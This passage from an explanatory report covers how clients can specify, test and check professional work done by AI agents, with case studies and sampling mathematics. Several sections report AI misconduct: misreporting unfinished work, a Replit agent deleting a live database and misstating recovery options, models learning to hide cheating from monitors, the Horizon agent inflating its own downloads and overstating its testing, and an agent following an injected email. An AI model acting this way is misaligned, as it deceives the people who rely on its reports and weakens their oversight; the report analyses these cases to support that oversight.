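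These rates come from tasks that researchers chose because cheating was possible or tempting, so they don't predict how often an agent will cheat on a contract review. They do suggest that the rate depends heavily on the setting, and that a client therefore has to test the agent on the kind of work the client needs done. A handful of trials won't be enough, because an agent that cheats in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of getting through ten runs without cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies groups of agents, used 84 agents per condition in most of its experiments. Over 84 runs, the same agent would have about a 1% chance of showing no cheating.

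Most professional work has no automatic test that an agent could edit, but it does have proxies for quality, such as completed checklists and matching totals. A contract-review agent whose training rewarded complete checklists might tick "governing law reviewed" without opening the annex that changes the governing law. A reconciliation agent might post an unexplained $312 difference to a "miscellaneous" account so that the totals match.

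### Agents that report unfinished work as done

The simplest way to raise a score is to claim that unfinished work is finished. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, reports tests for this. Testers gave models coding tasks that they couldn't complete, for example because a needed resource was missing, and counted how often the models misrepresented what they had done. The older o3 did so in 47% of cases and GPT-5 in 17%. When web-browsing tools returned errors, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The rates from real conversations are more relevant to everyday use, since most real requests can be fulfilled.

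Agents have also made false reports outside tests. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin said that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it.

Penalising a model whenever its written reasoning, the notes it produces while working, mentions a shortcut can teach it to hide the shortcuts it takes. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts in one training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that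 a model under strong pressure to keep its reasoning free of any stated intention to cheat learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.

A contract can create the same pressure. Suppose a client deducts $50 from the fee for every item that the agent's monthly report lists as unresolved. The provider will adjust the agent's instructions, or retrain it, until the deductions fall. If the list shrinks from 40 items to 16, the agent may have resolved 24 more items or stopped reporting them, and the report alone doesn't show which. A client should therefore penalize the provider only for problems that the agent didn't report and somebody else found.

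The client should also avoid paying based on the agent's account of its work. For the monthly close, the bank's statement is better evidence than the agent's note that all 5,000 items reconcile. If the agent reports that it phoned the supplier about the changed bank details, the phone system should have a record of the call. Logs that the provider's software writes automatically are better than the agent's description, if the agent can't edit them. There is no outside record for a judgment such as "this indemnity clause is acceptable", so somebody qualified has to read the clause.

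### An agent that watched its download counts

In a recent experiment described in *Horizon Labs Report*, Wuhrmann, Schmotz and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 an empty account on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. They gave it a measurable goal, to earn real adoption, and a lot of freedom. Over seven weeks the agent, named Horizon, published 38 small models for narrow jobs such as restoring punctuation or detecting prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system). People downloaded them more than 50,000 times. Horizon worked an average of 16 minutes a day. It usually started work at about 10:00 UTC, when Hugging Face refreshes its download counts, looked at which models were popular and improved those.

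This resembles the job centres that organised their work around the day of measurement, but the centres chose when to record a result, while Horizon had no control over the counting. It used the download figures to judge demand, which serves users well as long as the downloads come from people who want the models, as most seem to have done. Wuhrmann and colleagues found 143 software projects that used the models. They also had two other AI models check every action for cheating, and found that Horizon had downloaded its own models six times, adding 42 downloads.

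The evidence about quality is more mixed. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that Horizon's models were often the best of their size on new tests, and that Horizon released the version that did best on a separate validation set even when that version scored worse on the published benchmarks. But they also quote an outside study by Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, which found that Horizon's injection detector scored highest on contract documents partly because it responded to any edit, hostile or not. A law firm that bought the detector for its score could end up with a tool that flags honest amendments.

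Neely (2026), in *The hour is no longer the unit of cost*, describes two further lapses. Horizon stated in its documentation that it had kept benchmark data out of training, but 137 of the 5,000 prompts in one benchmark were in the training data. It also used test scores to adjust a setting and noted that it would "disclose if asked". Wuhrmann and colleagues, however, report finding no evidence of misalignment in Horizon's claims about its models. If Neely's account is right, Horizon earned its downloads fairly but overstated how carefully it had tested its products, and a buyer would have had no easy way to know.

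The experiment covers one model in one market, with researchers watching throughout. A mistake by the researchers led Horizon to believe that a research lab was running it, which may have affected its behaviour. At the model's list prices, the run would have cost about $1,030, not counting the researchers' time.

### Penalties that work on people but not on models

In the Dutch job programme, the fear of losing the next contract kept companies from sending back many difficult cases. The same fear affects an AI vendor but not the model, which doesn't remember a reprimand on the next job unless the provider stores it or retrains the model. A person who knew they were cheating against the user's wishes would probably worry about getting caught. METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating matched what the user intended, and it answered no each time.

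Dismissing an AI agent also achieves less than dismissing a person, because a client that changes vendor may get the same underlying model under a different name. Before switching, the client should ask both vendors which model they use. Human professionals are also checked by their colleagues. A junior auditor may refuse to sign a false working paper or report the partner who asked for it, but an agent checking the work of another copy of the same model is less likely to notice an error that both tend to make.

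Some remedies work better on models than on people. The provider can change an instruction for every copy of the agent overnight or remove its access to the test files. It can also run the agent on the same case a hundred times. An accountant would refuse to do this, and the client would learn little from the results because the accountant would remember the earlier attempts.

### When the client games the measure

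If the fee depends on the client accepting the work, a client can avoid paying by rejecting the work and using it anyway. This is a bigger risk for information than for goods, since a client can't give back a legal memo it has read. When quality is hard to prove, the provider can't easily show that the rejection was unjustified. If one client in ten does this, a provider has to charge the others about 11% more to earn the same income.

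A deemed acceptance clause, which treats a client's silence as acceptance, protects the provider from clients who never reply. It also lets undiscovered mistakes count as successes, so the provider gains from a short review window. If silence means rejection instead, the client gains from never replying. Requiring the client to give a reason for every rejection helps a little, because an arbitrator can then check the reason.

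Clients can also exploit the rules of a billing system. Under Intercom's rules, a handoff to a human costs $0.99 if the client puts the instruction in one of the agent's procedures, and nothing if the client makes it a general escalation rule for the whole account. A client could have the agent identify the customer, collect the documents and look up the order, and then use a general rule to pass the case to its staff for free. Intercom decided to charge for handoffs because its agent was doing much of the work on such cases and the company was earning nothing from them.

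The client can also cheat by inspecting less often than it promised. *Adaptive Contracts* shows that a client can, in theory, cut its inspection costs towards zero by inspecting very rarely and promising a very large payment for work that passes. The provider then depends on the client keeping to the promised inspection rate. If a contract pays a $100 bonus on the one document in ten that the client inspects, and the client quietly inspects one in fifty, the provider's expected bonus falls from $10 to $2 per document. Unless a neutral party draws the sample, the provider would need many months of data to distinguish underinspection from bad luck.

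Finally, a client can avoid payment by supplying poor data. Suppose a provider's agent reads clean invoices with 96% accuracy and blurred scans with 85%, and the client pays $5,000 a month only if overall accuracy reaches 95%. If 5% of the invoices are blurred scans, overall accuracy is 95.5% and the provider collects the fee. If 20% are blurred, accuracy falls to 93.8% and the client pays nothing for the month's work. This can happen without the client intending it, because the client has little reason to replace an old scanner while the provider bears the cost of the errors.

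There is little systematic evidence on how often clients do any of these things to AI providers. The last dispute is easier to settle when an agent did the work than when an accountant did. If the provider keeps a dated copy of every document as it arrived, and the same model version is still available, an arbitrator can rerun the agent separately on the clean documents and the blurred ones.

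## Writing the specification

The provider that lost its fee over blurred scans is in dispute with its client because their contract didn't state how good the scans had to be. That standard belongs in the specification, the part of a contract that describes the work, the conditions for doing it and how the parties will judge the result. Courts rarely interpret the specification of a large service contract, because the parties usually settle. One exception is the dispute between Indiana and IBM over welfare applications. A client that hires an AI agent has to settle the same points, although that dispute involved no AI agents.

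### How three courts read one contract

In December 2006 Indiana hired IBM and several partner companies to modernise and run its system for deciding who qualifies for benefits such as food stamps. A website, call centres and central processing replaced meetings with a caseworker. The ten-year, $1.3 billion contract had more than 160 pages and 44 attachments.

Justice David (2016), in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, the judgment of the Indiana Supreme Court, describes how the contract defined good work. It listed policy objectives, such as accurate and timely decisions on applications. The parties had to read any unclear term in line with these objectives, but the objectives could not "change or expand" IBM's duties. Eight standards measured IBM's performance:

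1. keeping to the terms of the contract
2. following the agreed work plans and milestones
3. meeting the requirements for each service, including numerical targets
4. passing audits
5. attending meetings
6. reporting accurately and on time
7. satisfying the state
8. making efforts to help the state achieve its policy objectives

IBM also owed fixed sums, called liquidated damages, when it missed certain targets. But the service levels, which covered the accuracy of processing, applied only from the final stage, Steady State, when the new system would be running in all 92 counties. The rollout stopped at 59 counties, so the service levels never took effect.

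The contract also assumed that Indiana would have no serious economic downturn. If one occurred, IBM could request a change order but had no automatic right to easier terms.

Call centre problems and late decisions began in the first 12 counties. Then the 2008 recession more than doubled unemployment, floods hit the state, and Indiana expanded IBM's work eleven times. IBM never asked for a change order to account for the recession. State officials praised the project in public, and in December 2008 the governor called the new system "far better" than the old one. Three months later the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems. IBM objected that many of the problems didn't relate to any measure in the contract, but it agreed to a plan to correct them. Indiana ended the contract in October 2009, after paying more than $437 million, and each side sued the other.

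The state could end the contract for cause only if a breach, or a series of breaches, was "material considering this Agreement as a whole". The courts disagreed about where to look to decide whether a breach was material.

| Court | What it treated as central | Late processing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 2012 | Benefits the state received | IBM had made up for it by paying liquidated damages | No material breach |
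| Court of Appeals, 2014 | Policy objectives | It went to the heart of the contract | Material breach |
| Supreme Court, 2016 | The contract's own standards | It counted, whatever IBM had paid | Material breach |

The trial judge awarded IBM about $52 million but blamed both sides, writing that "Neither party deserves to win this case", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State must pay $52M over terminated welfare contract*. Justice David agreed with IBM that the policy objectives could not create duties by themselves, but he considered them under the eighth standard. He considered the state's dissatisfaction under the seventh because it was reasonable, as IBM's own executives had admitted. He did not accept the recession as an excuse because IBM hadn't used the change procedure.

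In *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019), the court upheld damages of $128 million. IBM had to pay $78.2 million after deductions for what the state owed it, mainly for equipment and subcontracts. Most of the damages covered the cost of a replacement system that brought back local offices and face-to-face contact. Justice Slaughter dissented on this point, arguing that IBM had never agreed to build such a system and that the state was better off than if IBM had kept its promises.

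The length of the contract didn't prevent any of this. A drafter could have avoided much of the argument by giving each objective its own measure, or by stating that the objective was only a guide. Some measures needed to apply from the first day. Pillsbury's *Indiana vs. IBM*, a law firm's commentary on the 2012 ruling, notes that the parties had left some service levels to be settled after signing. The penalties that did apply were $500 to $5,000 a month, compared with an average fee of about $12 million a month. Pillsbury recommends a right to terminate after a set number of failures, such as missing the same target three months in a row. With such a clause, both sides would have known in 2009 whether the state had the right to terminate.

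The contract also needed to say what would happen if the assumption about the economy proved wrong. For example, it could have given IBM more time and a set fee for each extra application if applications exceeded the forecast by 20% for two months. IBM would probably have charged for accepting the risk under any version that left the risk with IBM. Under the actual contract, IBM carried that risk, apparently without noticing.

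### The parts and the failures they prevent

A statement of purpose helps prevent a provider from following every instruction yet delivering something useless. It should also state its own legal force, which the parties in Indiana disputed. Agents also need clear instructions. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests agents on building financial spreadsheets. Misread instructions accounted for 44% of the errors, and stronger agents misread them no less often. One agent used simple interest although the task required the Canadian compound method. Seven agents gave an account's balance (933.6 million) instead of its cash-flow movement (26.4 million). The client can reduce such errors by including a worked figure from an earlier period.

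Stating the scope and its exclusions prevents arguments over extra work. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) advises starting from the business process and stating which tasks the agent will do, which decisions it may make and where a person must review them. It warns that if a contract defines success only for the agent, the agent may work but bring no benefit. Providers also have a reason to understate the scope so that they can win the job and sell the rest later.

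A list of inputs the client must supply prevents disputes like the one over the scans. It should cover documents, access to systems, and people who can answer questions and make decisions. Mayer Brown adds that a missing input shouldn't automatically excuse the provider. The provider should report it promptly, continue with the rest of the work and show that the missing input caused the failure. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) advises checking real records before settling the specification, because they often have missing fields, mixed units, and blanks that mean several things.

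A specification prevents guessing if it accepts results other than an answer. Song distinguishes abstaining when evidence is missing, escalating when a responsible person should decide, and asking the client to clarify an ambiguous request. In one of Song's tests, a program had to divide 600 kilowatts of demand between two data centres. The record for one centre was missing, and a common coding shortcut treated it as zero, so the program reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts that might not exist. An agent makes the same mistake if it reports "no indemnity clause" because it couldn't open an annex.

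A list of forbidden actions prevents a good average from hiding a serious breach. In Song's invented example, a new version of an agent that approves product reviews raises the pass rate from 91% to 93.5% but publishes three reviews containing personal data. A ban on publishing such data would block that version's release. Software outside the AI model should enforce the bans, since the model may ignore an instruction. In *AccountAgent* (2026), a design for accounting software, access rights stop any one role from both recording and approving a transaction.

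The required records make it possible to settle later disputes. Mayer Brown suggests access to logs, prompts, test results and the identity of each model version, in an agreed format and for some time after the contract ends.

A baseline prevents the client from paying for results it would have had anyway. It should record what the client's staff achieve now, what a cheap conventional tool would achieve, and what would justify recalculating the baseline, such as a large change in volume.

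The second measure discourages the provider from gaming the first, because it gets worse when the provider takes the easy way to a high score. For example, an agent could avoid every forbidden action by passing every case to a person. Song therefore limits the share of cases that the agent hands over despite having the evidence and authority to decide.

An acceptance test gives both sides the same definition of "finished". Because an agent's answers vary from run to run, Mayer Brown recommends that the parties agree on a set of cases and the thresholds to be met on them. Song runs each case several times and counts it as passed only if the agent succeeds every time. An agent that gets a case right 95% of the time will get it right five times in a row only 77% of the time.

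Finally, a change procedure keeps the work from drifting away from what the client tested. When an AI company withdraws a model, Song treats its replacement as a new release that has to pass the tests again. Any system that tunes the agent must be unable to change the agent's scoring criteria. *Outsourcing in the Age of AI* (2026), by ISG, a consultancy that advises on outsourcing contracts, recommends a formal change whenever the agent gains significantly more autonomy. It also recommends adding principles, as formal relational contracts do, because detailed rules can't keep up with AI. After Indiana, a drafter who adds principles should state whether breaching them breaches the contract.

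### Specifications that software can read

Engineers have begun to write parts of specifications in formats that software can check or enforce. Three proposals from 2026 show how much of the work these formats can cover.

Song's behaviour contract has five parts: the context, including the evidence the agent needs; the inputs it will accept; the acceptable outcomes; a verdict (the procedure for grading a run); and limits on time, cost and tool use. To pass the verdict, a run must pass both checks by ordinary code and grading by an AI model. Each rule has a permanent number, so tests and log entries can refer to it. Song suggests starting with one decision and 8 to 20 test situations. The format can express judgment and uncertainty, but it depends on somebody having thought of the situation, and the graders can miss the same things the agent misses. Song has not yet tested the method in a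 controlled study with a real model.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) concentrates on resources. It starts from a case in which two agents sent each other requests for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Its contract format has seven parts, covering inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resources, time, success criteria and stopping conditions. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out can't exceed its own. On 70 programming problems, agents with contracts used 90% fewer tokens than agents without them. The agents with contracts solved 52.9% of the problems, against 60.0% for those without. The difference could be due to chance or to a real loss of quality.

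The software can count the tokens a model call uses only when the call ends, so it can stop the next call but not the one in progress. In one trial, it stopped an agent with a 40,000-token budget after the agent had used 56,000. Success is also scored as a weighted total, so high scores on some criteria can outweigh a failure on another. A client should therefore specify that the agent must be stopped if it takes a forbidden action.

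*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes the strictest of the three. Before an agent can take any action that the contract covers, it has to supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if it fails. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip with a budget of €2,000. It may send a passport only to the consulate and may book only hotels rated 7 or higher. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later to send the passport to an address from a malicious email. The Airlock blocks both attempts without having to detect the commission or the attack. It releases the agency's €300 fee only when the agent proves that it has booked three nights and obtained the visa.

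These guarantees cover only what the parties wrote in formal terms. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a contract for a flight and a hotel could be fulfilled with bookings on different dates if it doesn't require the dates to match. For matters of judgment, such as hotel ratings, the parties appoint an "expert", such as an AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as true. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from that model. The researchers have proved the guarantees but have not yet measured how often agents can find the proofs.

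The table applies the formats to an agent that reviews contracts.

| Rule | Behaviour contract | Agent Contracts | Proof-carrying contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $6 on computing per review | States the limit | Enforces it, but one call can overshoot | Enforces it if each call has a known maximum cost |
| Never send the text to outsiders | States the ban for other software to enforce | Can leave out the email tool | Blocks the message |
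| Reach no conclusion if an annex is missing | States this directly | Can reject the incomplete input | Can block the report if the system records which files arrived |
| Find the clauses a careful lawyer would question | Compares results with experts' answers | Needs a quality score from elsewhere | Needs an appointed expert |

Software can prove that a review has an entry for every type of clause, but not that the entries are right. A client can use these formats for permissions, budgets and completeness, but still needs a specification in ordinary language for the rest. The specification should state whether the formal or the ordinary-language version prevails if they conflict.

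### An agent that reviews supplier contracts

Suppose a manufacturer pays an AI vendor $40 for each supplier contract the vendor's agent reviews, as in the case where the agent missed a clause renewing a software licence for three years. The specification could look like this.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Buyers must know, before they sign, of any term that could cost over $50,000 or bind the company for over a year. The provider must report such terms even if they are not on the list of clause types. |
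| Scope | Final drafts of supply contracts in English, with every annex. No construction contracts, negotiation or opinion on the supplier's finances. |
| Inputs | The client supplies the full text, its standard contract and a lawyer who answers questions within two working days. The provider reports a missing file within one day. |
| Acceptable results | For each of 12 clause types: risk, no risk, clause absent, cannot tell, or refer to a lawyer. Each risk quotes the clause, and "cannot tell" names the missing evidence. |
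| Forbidden actions | Contacting the supplier, editing or approving the contract, sending the text outside listed systems. |
| Records | A dated copy of each file, the pages the agent opened, its instructions and the model version, for six years after the supplier contract ends. |
| Baseline | The results of the client's staff and of a keyword search on 100 past contracts that two lawyers have reread. |
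| Second measure | False alarms per contract, and referrals to a lawyer that the documents could have settled. |
| Acceptance test | Sixty unseen contracts with planted flaws, which the agent reviews three times each. |
| Changes | A new model version, clause type or standard contract requires notice and a new test. |

The purpose is broad because the provider would otherwise look only for the 12 listed clause types. The $50,000 threshold gives the duty to report a limit that an arbitrator can apply. Without one, the provider might have to report anything a lawyer could dislike.

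The client supplies its standard contract so that the agent can compare each draft with it. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes making this comparison in both directions, which shows which of the client's usual protections are missing and what the supplier has added, such as the renewal clause.

Some clauses deserve more weight than others. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), which tests how well models draft 22 types of clause, considers both the frequency and the severity of failures. The manufacturer could class unlimited liability, long automatic renewals and exclusivity as critical, and give a late-payment charge much less weight.

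The baseline and the second measure can be combined if the client puts a price on each kind of error. Suppose a contract contains 2.4 risky clauses on average, a missed one costs the company an expected $400, and a lawyer spends ten minutes, worth $25, dismissing each false alarm.

| Reviewer | Risks found | False alarms per contract | Price of review | Total cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
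| Client's staff | 70% | 0.4 | $150 | $448 |
| Keyword search | 55% | 3 | $5 | $512 |
| Careful agent | 90% | 2 | $40 | $186 |
| Agent that flags every clause | 100% | 20 | $40 | $540 |

If the bonus depended only on the share of risks found, it would go to the agent that flags every clause, and the client would be better off using its own staff. The $400 cost of a missed clause is the least certain number in the calculation because the client can only estimate it from past losses, but the ranking of the two agents stays the same unless that cost is more than about $1,900.

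For the acceptance test, the client's lawyers can plant flaws in real contracts. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) presents a benchmark built this way, with ten types of planted flaw. Suppose that 40 of the flaws in the 60 contracts are critical. Requiring the agent to find all 40 in all three runs would be too strict, because an agent that catches each flaw 98% of the time would fail about 91% of the time. If the pass mark is 36 out of 40 in every run, the same agent passes more than 99% of the time, and one that catches each flaw 85% of the time passes about 2% of the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but in practice an agent tends to miss the same flaw repeatedly. Zero tolerance is reasonable for the forbidden actions, because the client can block them by giving the agent read-only access and no email.

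After that, the client accepts each review once it has an entry for all 12 clause types and a program has confirmed that every quotation appears in the contract. The client then owes the $40 but keeps its rights if a missed clause is found later. The vendor no longer has the ten-day window that would have protected it from the renewal mistake, so it may ask for a higher price.

When the vendor wants to change the model, it gives 15 days' notice and repeats the test on contracts the agent hasn't seen. The client compares the results for each clause type as well as the overall result, because a new version might raise the overall result from 92% to 94% but find only five of ten automatic renewals where the old one found nine. The old version stays in use until the new one passes. If the AI company has withdrawn the old model and the new one fails, the client can suspend the work without paying.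 The head of the legal department can stop the agent at any time. If there are more than 80 contracts in a month, the deadline for the extra ones is four days instead of two.

### What changes for a monthly close

In a monthly close, the client can use the accounting records to specify the output more exactly. *OfficeTown* (2026) provides a useful model, a test case in which an agent has to reconcile a company's customer deposits, card payments and supplier credits. The agent receives a brief, the operating data, a workbook and a memo that lists missing evidence. It must leave the original files unchanged, explain any difference it can't resolve, and name the evidence needed before anyone adjusts the accounts. The graders use 13 criteria, some critical and some less so.

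When an agent closes a company's books, the specification should allow it to report a $312 difference as unexplained, but not to post the $312 to a "miscellaneous" account. The agent also shouldn't approve its own entries or change a supplier's bank details. If the client pays for closing the books within three days, it could also measure the value of corrections over the following 60 days, since a rushed close tends to need more of them.

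The baseline needs particular care because rule-based software already does much of this work. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, planted errors in the accounts and tax filings of invented Brazilian companies. They priced each missed error at the legal penalty, adjusted in some cases for the chance of an audit, and each false alarm at 250 reais of professional time.

| Method, first study | Average cost per company (reais) |
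|---|---|
| Reporting every type of error | 28,110 |
| Doing nothing | 24,360 |
| DeepSeek agent | 13,955 |
| Gemini agent | 12,331 |
| Rule-based program | 9,140 |

Both agents look valuable compared with doing nothing, but the rule-based program had the lowest average cost. Its lead over the Gemini agent was small enough to be chance. The agents also had an unfair advantage, because they could open a file containing information about the planted errors. In a later study without that flaw, a stronger set of rules still beat the best agent, at 108 reais against 5,699 with clean scans and 4,937 against 5,986 with poor ones. Theodoro and Theodoro also found that using a model only to transcribe the scanned pages for the rules cost less than letting an agent add its own findings to those of the rules, though they call this result exploratory. All the companies were synthetic. Still, a client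 should ask the provider to beat the best rules the client could buy, and should let the provider use rules wherever they work.

### What changes for a market-entry study

Suppose a maker of kitchen equipment commissions a study on whether to start selling in Poland. It can't specify an outcome such as profits in Poland, because those would be as hard to attribute to the study as to other strategy advice. If the company decides against entering, nobody will learn whether the study was right. A success fee would also bias the advice, since the provider could earn it only by recommending entry.

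The specification therefore has to describe the study itself. The study's purpose is to help decide, by a certain date, whether to open a subsidiary, use a distributor or stay out. An acceptable study recommends one of these, gives a range for sales and costs, and identifies the assumption that, if wrong, would reverse the recommendation. It may also conclude that the evidence doesn't support a choice. The specification should also set the level of detail. In *MBABench-2.0*, a task required a daily financial model, but one agent built a monthly approximation covering ten years.

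The client supplies its own costs and the amount it is prepared to lose. The provider must not invent interviews or use another client's confidential data, and it keeps a source for every figure and a record of every conversation. The client's managers write down their own forecast before the work starts, and a general-purpose AI model drafts a study for a few dollars. The provider has to improve on both. If the client counts sources as a sign of thoroughness, it should also measure the share that support the claims they accompany, because an agent can add a hundred references in a minute.

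For acceptance, a reviewer traces a sample of figures to their sources and changes an assumption in the spreadsheet to see whether the results respond sensibly. Someone who knows the Polish market and wasn't chosen by the provider judges whether the evidence supports the recommendation. That judgment is still an opinion, so the contract should name the person, or the method for choosing them, before anyone has seen the study.

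The question may change after the first interviews. Mayer Brown describes deals that begin with an "assist" phase, billed by time because nobody can define the work yet, and move to a fixed price once the work can be defined. Here the client could pay for two weeks of exploration, rewrite the specification and then agree a price for the study. It could also ask for ten predictions it can check within a year, such as a competitor's price or a change in import rules, and consider how many were right when deciding whether to hire the provider again.

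## Checking the work

A specification helps a client only if the client can afford to check whether the provider met it. The manufacturer in the earlier example pays $40 for each contract the agent reviews, compared with $150 for a review by its own staff. If a staff lawyer then rereads every contract in full, the total is $190, more than the company paid before it bought the agent. The saving therefore depends on how much cheaper it is to check work than to do it, which varies widely between professional tasks.

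### From reconciliations to strategy advice

The table runs from the cheapest work to check to the most expensive.

| Work | How the client can check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and reconciliations | A program recomputes every total and compares it with the bank's records | Whether a payment should have happened at all |
| Citations | A program looks up the source and the quotation, and a person reads the passage | Whether a better source exists |
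| Completeness of a search | An expert reads a random sample of what the search left out | Rare items that the sample happens to miss |
| Legal judgment | A second lawyer repeats the analysis | Which lawyer is right if they disagree |
| Strategy advice | A reviewer tests the figures and the reasoning | Whether another strategy would have done better |

A program can recompute all 5,000 items in a monthly close at almost no cost, so there is no reason to check only some of them. But a program that only recomputes the items would also pass a $48,000 payment to a supplier with new bank details.

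Citations take more work to check. A program can confirm in a second that a court decision exists, but somebody has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reported that legal research tools sold in 2024 made things up in at least one in six test queries, even though they retrieved real documents before answering. Those products are old by now, but the full study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), also describes a difficulty that doesn't depend on their age. Judges build up the law over time, so even a lawyer may struggle to say which decision is the best authority.

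Checking a legal judgment costs about as much as making it. A client might pay for the check on a large acquisition, but not on a supply contract worth $20,000.

### What a random sample can show

When checking everything costs too much, the client can check n items chosen at random. If all of them are correct, the client can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. If the error rate is p, the chance that all n items are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is above about 3/n (the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3).

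An accountant who rechecks 300 of the 5,000 reconciled items and finds no mistakes can rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 1%, or about 50 wrong items. The batch size hardly matters, so 300 clean items out of 50,000 would support the same 1% limit. One mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the sample size, or 1.6% here. Two mistakes raise it to 6.3/n, or 2.1%. The parties should fix the sample size in advance, because a provider that can ask for another sample after each bad one will eventually get a clean one.

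These limits assume that the checker recognises every mistake. If the checker spots only 60% of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n. The client can measure the share a checker spots by planting errors in the sample, as it plants flaws in the contracts for an acceptance test.

A random sample of items is also a poor way to find one expensive mistake, because the 300 items have only a 6% chance of including the $48,000 payment. Auditors often sample dollars instead. Suppose the 5,000 payments total $10 million. The accountant picks 300 of those dollars at random and examines the payment each one belongs to, which gives the $48,000 payment a 76% chance of selection. Some warning signs, such as changed bank details, are rare enough that the accountant can check every payment that has them.

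### How litigators check a document search

For years, lawyers have had to prove that software did a professional task well enough. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search millions of them. In technology-assisted review, lawyers judge a small set of documents and software extends their decisions to the rest. Bauer (2018) notes that courts used to assume human review was accurate unless the other side could show a deficiency. Courts began to ask for statistical evidence when software took over part of the reading.

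The main measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Precision is the share of the documents marked relevant that really are. An expert can easily estimate precision by rereading some of the marked documents. To estimate recall, the expert also has to sample the discarded documents, which lawyers call the null set, for relevant ones the review missed. The share of discarded documents that are relevant is called elusion.

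Suppose a review covers 100,000 documents and marks 20,000 as relevant, with a precision of 90%. An expert reads a random sample of 1,500 of the 80,000 discarded documents and finds 15 relevant ones.

- Relevant documents found: 20,000 × 90% = 18,000
- Relevant documents missed: 80,000 × 15/1,500 = 800
- Recall: 18,000 / (18,000 + 800) = 96%

The sample could easily have contained 9 or 24 relevant documents by chance. The 95% range for the elusion rate is about 0.6% to 1.6%, which corresponds to roughly 450 to 1,300 missed documents and a recall of 93% to 98%.

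A review can have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. If the software had marked only 1,000 documents and 900 of them were relevant, a 1% elusion rate among the other 99,000 would mean 990 missed documents and a recall of 48%. The defendants in *In re Valsartan, Losartan, and Irbesartan Products Liability Litigation*, before the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, included the drug maker Teva. According to the law firm Sidley, they reported 109 relevant documents in a sample of 15,000 discards, or 0.7%. Recall can't be calculated from that figure alone. The defendants had also refused to let the plaintiffs look at 5,000 discards, then checked their own work without telling the plaintiffs until shortly before asking the court to accept it. The court called the dispute "regrettable" and avoidable.

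Two 2018 orders from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois show how to settle such things beforehand. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc*, the parties had agreed to search by keyword, but the plaintiffs also wanted a random sample of the documents the search didn't return, with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. The drug company Mallinckrodt objected that this would be expensive but offered no evidence, and the judge ordered the sample. Such a sample needs about 2,400 documents, even if the company holds many millions.

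*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, goes further. Its protocol requires a sample of 3,000 documents:

- 500 that the review marked as relevant
- 500 that a human reviewer rejected
- 2,000 that the software excluded and nobody read

A lawyer who knows the case judges all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from. The party that did the review must give the other side the results and any relevant documents it had missed. If they disagree about whether the review is complete, a court-appointed expert decides, and either party can appeal to the judge. The same test applies when people do the whole review without software, but the sample includes 2,500 of the documents they rejected. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia also issued a validation protocol that bound both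 sides, in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020).

The Illinois protocol treats a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the others contain. This threshold doesn't suit contract review. Ten emails may prove the same fact, so missing three of them does little harm, but each missed renewal clause costs money.

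The method applies to other work better than the number does. Suppose the manufacturer's agent checks 500 contracts for 12 types of clause, making 6,000 entries. It correctly flags 1,080 risky clauses, raises 1,000 false alarms, and clears the other 3,920 entries. Lawyers reread 300 of the cleared entries and find nine risky. That suggests the agent missed about 118 risky clauses, for a recall of 90%, with a range of roughly 83% to 95%. At $25 an entry, the check costs $7,500, compared with $20,000 in fees for the agent. The check covers only the 12 listed types. To look for other risks, the lawyers would have to reread whole contracts.

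Weiner and Backhouse (2019) describe the disclosure of validation samples in litigation as one of the most contentious issues in software-assisted review, because it shows an opponent irrelevant documents and the lawyers' decisions about them. A client that hires an agent mostly avoids this problem because it already owns the documents.

### Paying for a costly check only when it helps

A client can check some deliverables more carefully than others. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, the client first sees a cheap, rough signal of quality, such as the length of an answer or the result of two quick tests. It then decides whether to pay for a better one, such as an expert's opinion. The contract sets a payment for each possible result, with and without the more expensive check. The provider knows these terms when it chooses which AI model to use, but the client can't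 see that choice.

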